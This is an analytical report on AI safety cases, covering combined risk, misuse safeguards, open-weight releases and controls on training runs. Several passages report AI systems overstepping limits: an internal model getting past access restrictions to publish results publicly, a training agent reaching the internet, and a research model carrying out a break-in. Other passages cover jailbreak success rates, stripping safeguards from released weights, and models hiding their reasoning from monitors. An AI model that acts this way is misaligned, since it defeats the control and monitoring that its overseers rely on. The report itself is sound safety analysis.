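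The five cases are unlikely to be independent. For example, all of them might assume that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) works through an example in which lower confidence in one assumption reduces confidence in the top-level claim. If the five cases share an assumption, losing confidence in it weakens all of them.

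The table compares four ways the doubts could be related, assuming 95% confidence in each safety case. In the third row, the reviewer has 97% confidence in a shared assumption, all five cases fail if it is false, and the remaining doubts are independent.

| How the doubts are related | Confidence that all five cases hold | Chance that all five fail together |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | 75% | 0 |
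| They are independent | 77% | About 1 in 3 million |
| They include one shared assumption | 87% | About 3% |
| They overlap completely | 95% | 5% |

When several safety cases share an assumption, the combined confidence is higher because the doubts overlap, but a failure is also much worse. An unnoticed fault in the shared assumption can make the developer wrong about every danger at once, whereas if the cases were independent, a mistake about cyberattacks would not affect the other four. A single figure for combined confidence doesn't show this difference, so a developer should also list the shared assumptions and test those hardest.

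The risks also add up. If each of five cases limits the chance of its harm to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harm could be as high as 1 in 2,000. RobotCorp's team started from an overall limit and divided it among the causes of harm. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one by one, and often lack or do not state a method for judging the total.

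Older industries have methods for weighing different risks together, including weighted sums and a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which lets a company accept an increase in one risk if it reduces other risks by at least as much. But these trade-offs require a common scale. A developer might be able to compare expected deaths from two kinds of attack, but it has no obvious way to offset deaths against discrimination or loss of privacy. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For catastrophic harms it probably should, because a low risk of scheming doesn't reduce the harm from a biological attack.

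### Harms that fall between cases

A measure that reduces one risk can increase another. In their weapons example, Feakins and colleagues note that training a model on human feedback, which helps it refuse dangerous requests, may also make it more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The safety case about weapons would record the training as an improvement, but no case would record the increase in sycophancy unless the developer had written one about that risk too. Sycophancy could matter a great deal in a hospital, where a triage tool might agree with a nurse who has wrongly dismissed a patient's chest pain.

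Some harms arise only when two risks combine. Google DeepMind's safety framework treats misuse, AI research and misalignment as separate categories, and the reviewers point out that it does not cover combinations of them. Suppose the misuse case assumes that the model does not actively help people evade its safeguards, while the scheming case assumes that no employee helps the model. Each case might be sound under its own assumption, but neither would cover an employee and a scheming model working together.

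Diffuse harms are even harder to assign. Ziosi and colleagues mention the erosion of trust, and effects on education and on users' judgement that build up over many conversations. A risk-specific case works best when the developer can describe a threat, design a test for it and recognise the harm when it happens. Someone who gradually stops checking what a model tells them may never have an identifiable incident, and tests of single conversations would miss the change. If developers write cases only for the harms that suit the method, they will leave out diffuse harms, however large those become.

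One remedy is to cover several hazards in one case. Feakins and colleagues sketch a case that covers both weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Covering both makes it easier to notice when a measure helps with one hazard but worsens the other. However, the sketch's top-level claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and addressing two hazards is not enough to support that. The sketch is only an illustration, but a real case built this way would have the same fault as Google DeepMind's.

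### Starting from the whole system

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues start with the people a system affects. The top-level claim in their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed, and that no group bears risk without benefit. Separate modules for the system and its models support this claim.

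The BIG argument addresses frontier risks in the module for the general-purpose model. For each dangerous capability, the safety case author argues either that the model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes with it or that controls reduce the risk. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues compare these capabilities to common-cause failures, which are a problem wherever the affected component is used. For instance, if a model hides its behaviour during tests, the evidence for both a triage tool and a recruitment tool built on it becomes doubtful. The BIG argument therefore keeps risk-specific arguments but connects them to the systems that depend on them.

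Conflicts between hazards are easier to see at the level of the system. One of their examples is a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires. If it misses a fire, people may die, but if it raises a false alarm, firefighters may be in the wrong place when a real fire starts. A developer whose safety case covered only missed fires could satisfy it by raising an alarm at any sign of smoke. The example therefore requires the service to detect at least 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images and to raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

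In another example, researchers changed the model itself to address a hazard in the setting. They had trained it to recommend drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden large change in the dose of one drug can seriously harm a patient. The model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients made one in 3%. After the researchers changed the model's inputs and added a training penalty for sudden changes, the model's rate fell to 8%. They could make this correction because they knew what the model was for, which patients it would affect and what clinicians already did.

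The developer of a general-purpose assistant does not have that information for every use, so companies and hospitals that build on it have to supply much of the argument. Even if they do, a harm that builds up across thousands of products, such as a general loss of trust, may be too small to notice in the case for any one of them. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues call for case studies of real AI systems, which would help show whether anyone can complete so large an argument. Within the module for the general-purpose model, 95% confidence in each of five capability arguments still gives no more combined confidence than it does in five separate cases.

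## Deliberate misuse and released model weights

Several of the harms that developers cover in separate safety cases, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, involve a person who wants to cause them. The door screws on the Southend train worked loose by themselves, so once the operator had retightened them, it could expect them to hold for a while. If a saboteur had been removing them, the same inspection would have shown only that the doors were sound that day.

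### Accident and attack

A failure rate describes how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker searches for an input that causes a failure, uses it repeatedly and may share it.

Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million, in no pattern anyone can learn. Model B does so for only one in a trillion, but those prompts all share a feature that a person could discover. With a billion ordinary interactions a day, A fails about 1,000 times a day and B about once in three years, so B looks a million times safer in random tests. Once someone finds the feature and posts it online, malicious users can make B fail whenever they want, although the model has not changed. The 3/n bound from clean tests does not cover a deliberate search for such a feature.

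Layered safeguards also protect less well against attackers than against chance failures. Two independent safeguards will almost never fail together by chance, because their failure probabilities multiply, but an attacker who can work on them one at a time and needs 20 hours for each gets past both in 40 hours. A safety case that covers misuse therefore has to estimate how much work an attack takes and how many people would do that much work.

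Security engineers have little experience of writing assurance cases. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017), in *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*, report that these were common in safety but not in security, although guidance existed and there had been some promising experiments. They thought the differences between the two fields did not look insurmountable and that writing a security case fitted the way evaluators usually work. Feakins and colleagues are warier, pointing out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and they expect the idea of a "national security safety case" to surprise safety engineers. So AI developers who write safety cases against misuse have even less of a track record to rely on than the one in nuclear power or rail. A published list of unresolved defeaters would also be useful to an attacker, a problem that railways mostly don't face.

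### A safety case against misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms of safety case against misuse, an inability argument and a control argument. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through an example of the control argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In their hypothetical, a developer's AI assistant could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a stated amount of expected harm.

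The developer first defines the attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The safeguards are training the model to refuse harmful requests, identity checks, filters on requests and answers, account bans with reports to the police, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily patching.

Next, the developer measures the effort needed to defeat the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer plots how many requests each tester gets fulfilled against hours spent. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds the time that getting around a ban would take, but lets them continue. To make the estimate cautious, it hires people who are better at this than novices, pays them well for success,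 and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. Testers can also attempt the easiest requests first, which a real novice could not always do.

The developer then uses what Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call an uplift model to turn effort into risk. In simplified form:

R = a × D × Σ f(t) × p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) is the share of attempts that people abandon or finish after time t, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The added risk is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. Safeguards reduce p(t) because evading them takes time. A novice who could achieve something in a month with an unrestricted model needs that month plus the time spent on evasion.

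Suppose, for example, that there are 100 attempts a year and the safeguards make each one take three times as long.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success with no model | Success with an unrestricted model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 25 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 5 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.075 | 1.35 | 0.345 |

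The safeguards cut the added risk by almost four-fifths, from 1.275 successes a year to 0.27. They work best on people who give up early. The five most persistent people account for more than 40% of the expected successes that remain. If the developer's limit were one extra success in ten years, it could not release this assistant even with these safeguards.

The last step is to show that the developer can respond in time when a safeguard fails. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulate what happens when a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, suddenly appears. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices still need time to carry out their plans. The developer promises to correct the problem within one month of identifying it, which leaves about two months to notice it. These figures are illustrative, and the argument fails for any harm that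 someone could cause within days of getting the model's answers.

This is a much better use of red-team results than reporting that skilled people tried and mostly failed. A reviewer can see which attackers the case covers and change any number to see how the result changes. The case also has serious weaknesses, some of which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues acknowledge. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and several claims rest on expert assessment alone. One is the completeness claim that the assistant can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along a single route. The definition of the attacker excludes professional criminal teams, so covering them requires a separate case.

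The uplift model also holds the number of attempts fixed, and no calculation can show whether that is right. If news of a working jailbreak doubled the number of people who tried, the risk would double too.

### What is left after the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The table shows what happens to the six safeguards above once a developer releases the weights.

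| Safeguard | After release |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Stays in the weights until someone trains it away |
| Identity checks | There are no accounts to check |
| Filters | Users can leave them out |
| Bans and reports to the police | The developer cannot see who is doing what |
| Rewards for reporting jailbreaks | The developer learns of the flaw but cannot correct existing copies |
| Daily patching | Reaches only the users who choose to install an update |

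The developer also can no longer withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o was sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

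The effort of removing safeguards no longer deters most attackers either, because only one of them has to do the work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. In the invented example, the risk then moves from the safeguarded column to the unrestricted one, and further training on dangerous subjects could raise it further. Training a model on ordinary data also sometimes weakens its safeguards by accident. The safety case therefore has to hold for every later version that anyone might make, whatever the legal duties of the people who make it.

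### Inability after worst-case training

The most direct response is for the developer to make the most dangerous version of the model itself and test it before releasing the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one from scratch. It trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

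The further training considerably improved gpt-oss's performance in biology, partly because the model no longer refused. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and about as well on average in tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. The training helped little in cybersecurity, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy treats a capability as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that the further-trained model was also below that level.

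This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. But Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the model because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the material on dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the failures in cybersecurity were general, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Better software around the model might correct some of these, although the alternatives the team tried added no more than four percentage points.

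### Small added risk

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what other open models already offered. On most biology tests, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level, so the company judged the added risk to be small. This argument is reasonable because withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one.

The conclusion of a safety case for an open model depends heavily on what the model is compared with. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected defenders. GLM-5.3 added nothing new by that comparison, but criminals could not download Mythos. Japan's AI Safety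 Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as Z.ai's previous open model, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A safety case should compare a new open model with what attackers can actually use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions also accumulate. If ten releases each raise the risk by 10% over the previous one, the total rises to 2.6 times its starting level, though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well. Developers could also compare every release with the level of risk on one fixed date.

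### Resistance to tampering and release in stages

A control argument would still hold after a model's weights are released if nobody could remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues find that this is far from possible. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, but when other researchers test them, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Even a model that withstood thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, a twenty-fifth of the novice's budget in the misuse case. Running a model that large is harder, and Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk among attackers with more resources.

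Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, because further training cannot reactivate what a model never learned. This supports an inability argument more than a control argument. Some researchers have greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats this way, but OpenAI halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect. A model that lacks the knowledge can still use a document that someone gives it. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so it is unclear what a developer could leave out.

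Staged release lets a developer learn more about a model before publishing its weights, which can't be undone. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Z.ai published them two weeks later. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, present this as staged release in practice, with vetted security partners testing the model first. A month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, a competitor, but such high figures suggest that two weeks of preparation did not produce a strong control argument.

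Staged release can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the months before GLM-5.3 appeared. A developer could include such a period in its safety case if it showed how many of the vulnerabilities defenders had fixed by the end of it.

### The case for openness

Releasing weights also makes some safety evidence easier to obtain. Within about nine weeks of GLM-5.3's release, at least four outside organisations had published or reported evaluations of it, including government bodies in the United States and Japan. Access to the weights lets outsiders study a model's internal activity and use certain methods for estimating rare failures. They do not have to trust the developer's account, whereas the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case often had to. A hospital that downloads a model can keep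 patients' notes on its own computers and be certain that nobody will change the model after it has been tested. Openness also spreads control over AI beyond a few companies and countries, which Tse and colleagues count among its main benefits.

The strongest safety argument for releasing weights is that open models help defenders more than attackers. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues leave this outside their safety case but note that their uplift model can represent it as a lower chance of success or less damage from each success. In the invented example, an unrestricted model raises expected successes eighteenfold, from 0.075 to 1.35 a year. Defenders would have to reduce the damage per success by about 94% to return the risk to its original level. That may be achievable for software, since one patch can protect millions of computers, but it is much harder to imagine for a biological weapon.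 The developer should also count only the help that defenders could not have got from a closed model with vetted access.

Outside scrutiny is most valuable before release, when it can still change the decision. Tse and colleagues recommend audits with full access to the weights, which a developer could arrange during a staged release. This would give the developer much of the benefit of openness while it could still withhold the weights.

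### How the argument ages

When the safety case for a closed model expires, the developer can still withdraw the model. If the weights have been released, it can only revise the safety case. An inability argument grows weaker as people find better ways to fine-tune the model and give it tools. The argument that releasing the model adds little risk tends to grow stronger, because more capable open models soon appear. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. An old model may therefore become more dangerous while adding less to the risk that other models already pose.

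Tse and colleagues respond by setting lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. It is hard to say how much lower they should be. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in October 2026 tests by the security firm Irregular. The models and tests differed, so these results do not show that gpt-oss itself has become more dangerous. A government institute could check whether it has by repeating OpenAI's worst-case training with current methods. It would not need OpenAI's permission, because the weights are public.

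## Safety cases for training runs and internal use

OpenAI never planned to release the research model that carried out most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A company that wrote safety cases only for public releases would have written none for that model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards so OpenAI could measure their full cyber abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

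Models can also cause harm when a company's own staff use them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one exercise, OpenAI told it to post its results only in the company's chat system, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post but could not undo the harm, which was slight, because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

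Someone could also steal a company's models or training methods before it deploys anything, as Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Westover compares a check at deployment to braking only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. Such a check also gives a company a reason to keep a model in-house, where it can still do harm.

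Company policies have only partly covered training and internal use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that developers' policies included tests during training and conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, but at the "High" level, it restricts only deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases.

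A rule that takes effect when a model crosses a threshold also depends on when the developer notices the crossing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. OpenAI sensibly tightened its monitoring on 7 August. If it had waited for confirmation, Astra would have run for another 25 days without the extra monitoring.

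### What the developer knows at each stage

Buhl and colleagues want developers to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy. But before training begins there is no system to test, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

| Stage | What exists | Evidence available | New source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A plan and a training environment | Smaller runs, earlier models, attacks on the environment | None until the run starts |
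| During training | A model that keeps changing | Tests of saved copies, monitoring records | The model acts many times without a person checking each action |
| Staff use | A model ready for real work | Behaviour tests, replays of past staff sessions | Access to the internet, company messages and source code |
| Public release | The model with its public safeguards | Alerts from staff use, outside testing | Many more users, some of them hostile |

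The developer has to forecast what the model will be able to do. Suppose it trains smaller versions with 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 of the planned computing power, and they solve 5%, 10% and 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The score doubles with each fourfold increase in computing power, so the developer forecasts 40% for the full run. Two more fourfold increases would give an impossible 160%, so the pattern must break somewhere, and three data points can't rule out a sudden jump before then. The developer therefore has to add a margin for error to the forecast and check it against the real model during training.

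Evidence about the environment is firmer, because the environment exists before the run and people can attack it. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models look for ways out of it. The weakness of this testing is that a training run is meant to produce a model stronger than the ones that tested the environment.

Research can also involve larger set-ups than any customer would use. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A developer would learn little about what such a group might do by testing a single agent.

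### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

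卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out what the three groups of guidelines contain.

- Technical safeguards: the developer repairs training tasks that reward cheating, tracks whether the model recognises tests, isolates the model in several layers and monitors it. It keeps records that nobody can alter.
- Operations: another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the argument, and each can veto the run.
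- Investigations: after a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find its cause. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings when the investigation ends.

The dissent report is the most valuable of these for a safety case, because it assigns someone to look for defeaters. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run immediately if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, so the safety case can still affect a run after it has begun.

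According to 卜, the monitoring should reliably catch known types of misbehaviour, but a developer still needs an argument about unknown types. Even a developer that follows every guideline has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and evolving, which is fair.

### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage, as 日本時事新聞 explains. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

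The kind of argument changes when a model moves from research to staff use. The argument during research is a control argument, since OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It does so because it thinks nobody can yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk and relies more on the model's good behaviour, along with filters and monitoring. The case for staff use is therefore partly a trustworthiness argument, which is much harder to support.

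OpenAI gathers evidence by testing the model for specific failures, such as bypassing security limits, and by replaying records of staff working with its coding agent. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) says that Astra had to pass a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal use.

The long-running model shows the limits of such tests. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed the failures that appeared in limited internal use, and the company paused access. It then trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious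 circumvention over the next several weeks.

That is a reasonable basis for letting a few people use the model under close monitoring. It is weak support for giving the model to the whole company, because a replay tests only failures that have already happened. Staff may also bring new tasks, as the public does.

### How long it takes to stop

OpenAI paused training twice in the late summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour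 and the safeguards. That hold is close to what a pre-training safety case should produce, since the company waited for evidence before taking the larger risk.

The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. An agent in training had gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. The September guidelines came out during this pause.

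OpenAI has since described a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the system itself fails, output from frontier research work stops too, just as a cut wire in the train door circuit has the same effect as an open door. But 35 seconds is a tiny part of the time that matters:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the order

In September, almost all of the delay was the time staff took to decide. OpenAI's August procedure aims for an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as immediate. If the 30-minute limit applied to the September alert, staff exceeded it by more than an hour and a half.

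Even the limits may be too generous, because they add up to an hour, which is how long the long-running model took to find a flaw in its restrictions. The September guidelines call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, but this might not have helped on 20 September, when a person responded within minutes and the decision still took hours. Stopping the work first and investigating afterwards would be safer. False alarms would then lose training time, but OpenAI already accepts considerable overhead for safety. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

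### Separate cases or one

A separate case for each stage is easier to review because it can be short and cover only what the people approving that stage need to know, such as the environment for a training run or the users for a release. It also means that nobody has to claim to know before training how the public will use the finished model.

A problem at one stage can carry over into another. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) mentions a guideline that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example to produce training data or to grade another model's answers. Suppose that in April a research model grades the answers used to train a product, and in June the company discovers that the model had been cheating on its tasks. If the research case closed when the research ended, nobody may think to reopen the product's case, although the product may have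 learned to satisfy a dishonest grader.

Assumptions can get lost in the same way. A safety case for training might need only weak evidence of good behaviour because the model is isolated. If the team responsible for staff use adopts the conclusion that the model is "safe" without that condition, the team would be relying on isolation that no longer exists.

It would be better to have one case that covers the system's whole life, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, with a separate argument and decision at each stage. All stages would share one record of assumptions and unresolved defeaters. Findings from later stages would also inform earlier ones. For example, if users discovered an ability that the developer's tests had missed, the developer would have to revise its forecast for the next training run. OpenAI already does part of this by reviewing the alerts from staff use before a release.

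### A go or no-go decision

Suppose a developer plans a six-week training run in which a coding model will attempt 10 million tasks. The safety case prepared before training covers only this run in this environment. Separate arguments address theft of the model and later use by staff. The top-level claim is that the model has a less than 1% chance of acting on any outside system during the run, and three other claims support it.

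- Claim 1: the model will attempt to get out in no more than one task in 100,000. Evidence: records from smaller runs.
- Claim 2: an attempt will rarely succeed. Evidence: 300 attacks on the environment by the strongest existing models, all unsuccessful.
- Claim 3: monitoring will stop at least 95% of successful attempts before they reach an outside system. Evidence: drills with planted incidents.

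The first claim allows 100 attempts. From 300 clean tests, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, so up to one attempt could succeed on average. Monitoring reduces this to 0.05:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.05

The risk could be as high as about 5%, so the run cannot go ahead yet, but the developer does not have to cancel it. If the developer carries out another 1,200 attacks and all of them fail, the upper bound on an attack's chance of success falls to 0.2% and the bound on overall risk falls to 1%, which is right at the limit. Slightly more tests, if those attacks also fail, would bring the risk bound below the limit. If one attack succeeds, the developer has to repair the environment and restart the count.

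The calculation assumes that monitoring works as well against successful attempts as against planted ones. A model clever enough to get out may also be better at hiding what it is doing. If monitoring stopped only half of the successful attempts, the figure would rise from 1% to 10%. Part of the monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, which Fortune notes does not always reflect the model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to reduce this danger. A careful reviewer would still ask for drills in which the planted model tries to hide what it is doing.

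The case should also state in advance which observations would void it.

| Observation during the run | What it undermines | Who stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| A saved copy scores above the forecast range on hacking tasks | The attackers in the tests may have been too weak | The head of evaluations |
| Attempts exceed one in 100,000 tasks | Claim 1 | The safety engineer on duty |
| Anyone finds an unapproved route to the internet | Claim 2 | The security engineer on duty, for every run that shares the environment |
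| Monitoring misses more than one planted incident in 20 | Claim 3 | The safety engineer on duty |
| Nobody resolves a serious alert within the time limit | Claim 3 | The software, automatically |

Each person listed in the table must be able to stop the run alone. OpenAI's August procedure pages the safety, security and research teams together, which makes a response more likely but also lets each team wait for another to act. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that a system is under control only if a particular person can notice serious trouble, object to a decision, halt the system and roll it back, and would face consequences for failing to act. McKee also wants someone to have used or tested the means of stopping the system.

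By that standard, OpenAI has shown that it can stop. But both pauses came after trouble had occurred, and neither shows that a senior reviewer would veto a run because its safety argument was weak. The reviewers include the head of research, who wants the run to succeed. The guidelines partly address this by holding a run's leaders responsible for its safety in their performance reviews.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, doubts that rules are the main problem. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that the company's culture of rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. A developer could make the veto depend less on culture by requiring every reviewer to sign before a stopped run restarts.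 An unsure reviewer could then keep the run stopped by not signing.

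## Whether reviewers can keep up with fast releases and superhuman systems

A reviewer who can stop a training run or a release also needs enough time to read the safety case and enough knowledge to judge it. Reviewers of frontier AI may have too little of both, because developers replace their models within months and a model may come to understand its own work better than the people assessing it.

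### How long a review takes

British regulators can assess a new reactor design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. The full process takes up to five years, and the review of Holtec's design, which left out the detailed stage, took just over two, according to *Holtec small modular reactor completes nuclear regulators design assessment* (Atherton, 2026). Rolls-Royce's small reactor entered the process in April 2022. The regulators spent 12 months agreeing the scope and schedule, then 16 months assessing the fundamentals. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expected the detailed assessment to take another 29 months, ending in December 2026 (ONR, *Active assessments*). The regulators now aim to assess a design within two years, not counting the preparation (ONR, *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*).

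Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, has shorter limits. According to its *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025), it must decide on a new safety case within 90 days and a revised one within 30, or tell the operator that it needs longer. If it plans to reject a new case, the operator can change and resubmit it, which restarts the 90 days.

Frontier models come out faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. The table shows how many models a developer would release at that pace during each kind of review.

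| Review | Length | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce reactor design | 57 months | About 24 |
| British target for a reactor design | 2 years | 10 |
| New offshore safety case | 90 days | 1 |
| Revised offshore safety case | 30 days | 0 |

Reviewing a safety case for an AI model can take less time than assessing a reactor. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case lasted three months, but the six reviewers worked on it only about a day a week. They could have put in the same hours in about three weeks of full-time work.

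However, extra staff cannot remove every delay. ONR finds that assessment goes fastest when the design is stable and the regulator has all the documents at the start, and that significant changes prolong it. A developer that is still adjusting a model's training and filters in the last weeks before release meets neither condition. It could freeze the model for a 30-day review, but that would use two-fifths of a 73-day cycle.

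### Four ways to save time

Developers could save time by reusing arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the idea of a library of "theories", ready-made arguments for particular assurance methods. A reviewer would check that a theory suits the new setting and that the developer has met its conditions, instead of examining the whole argument again.

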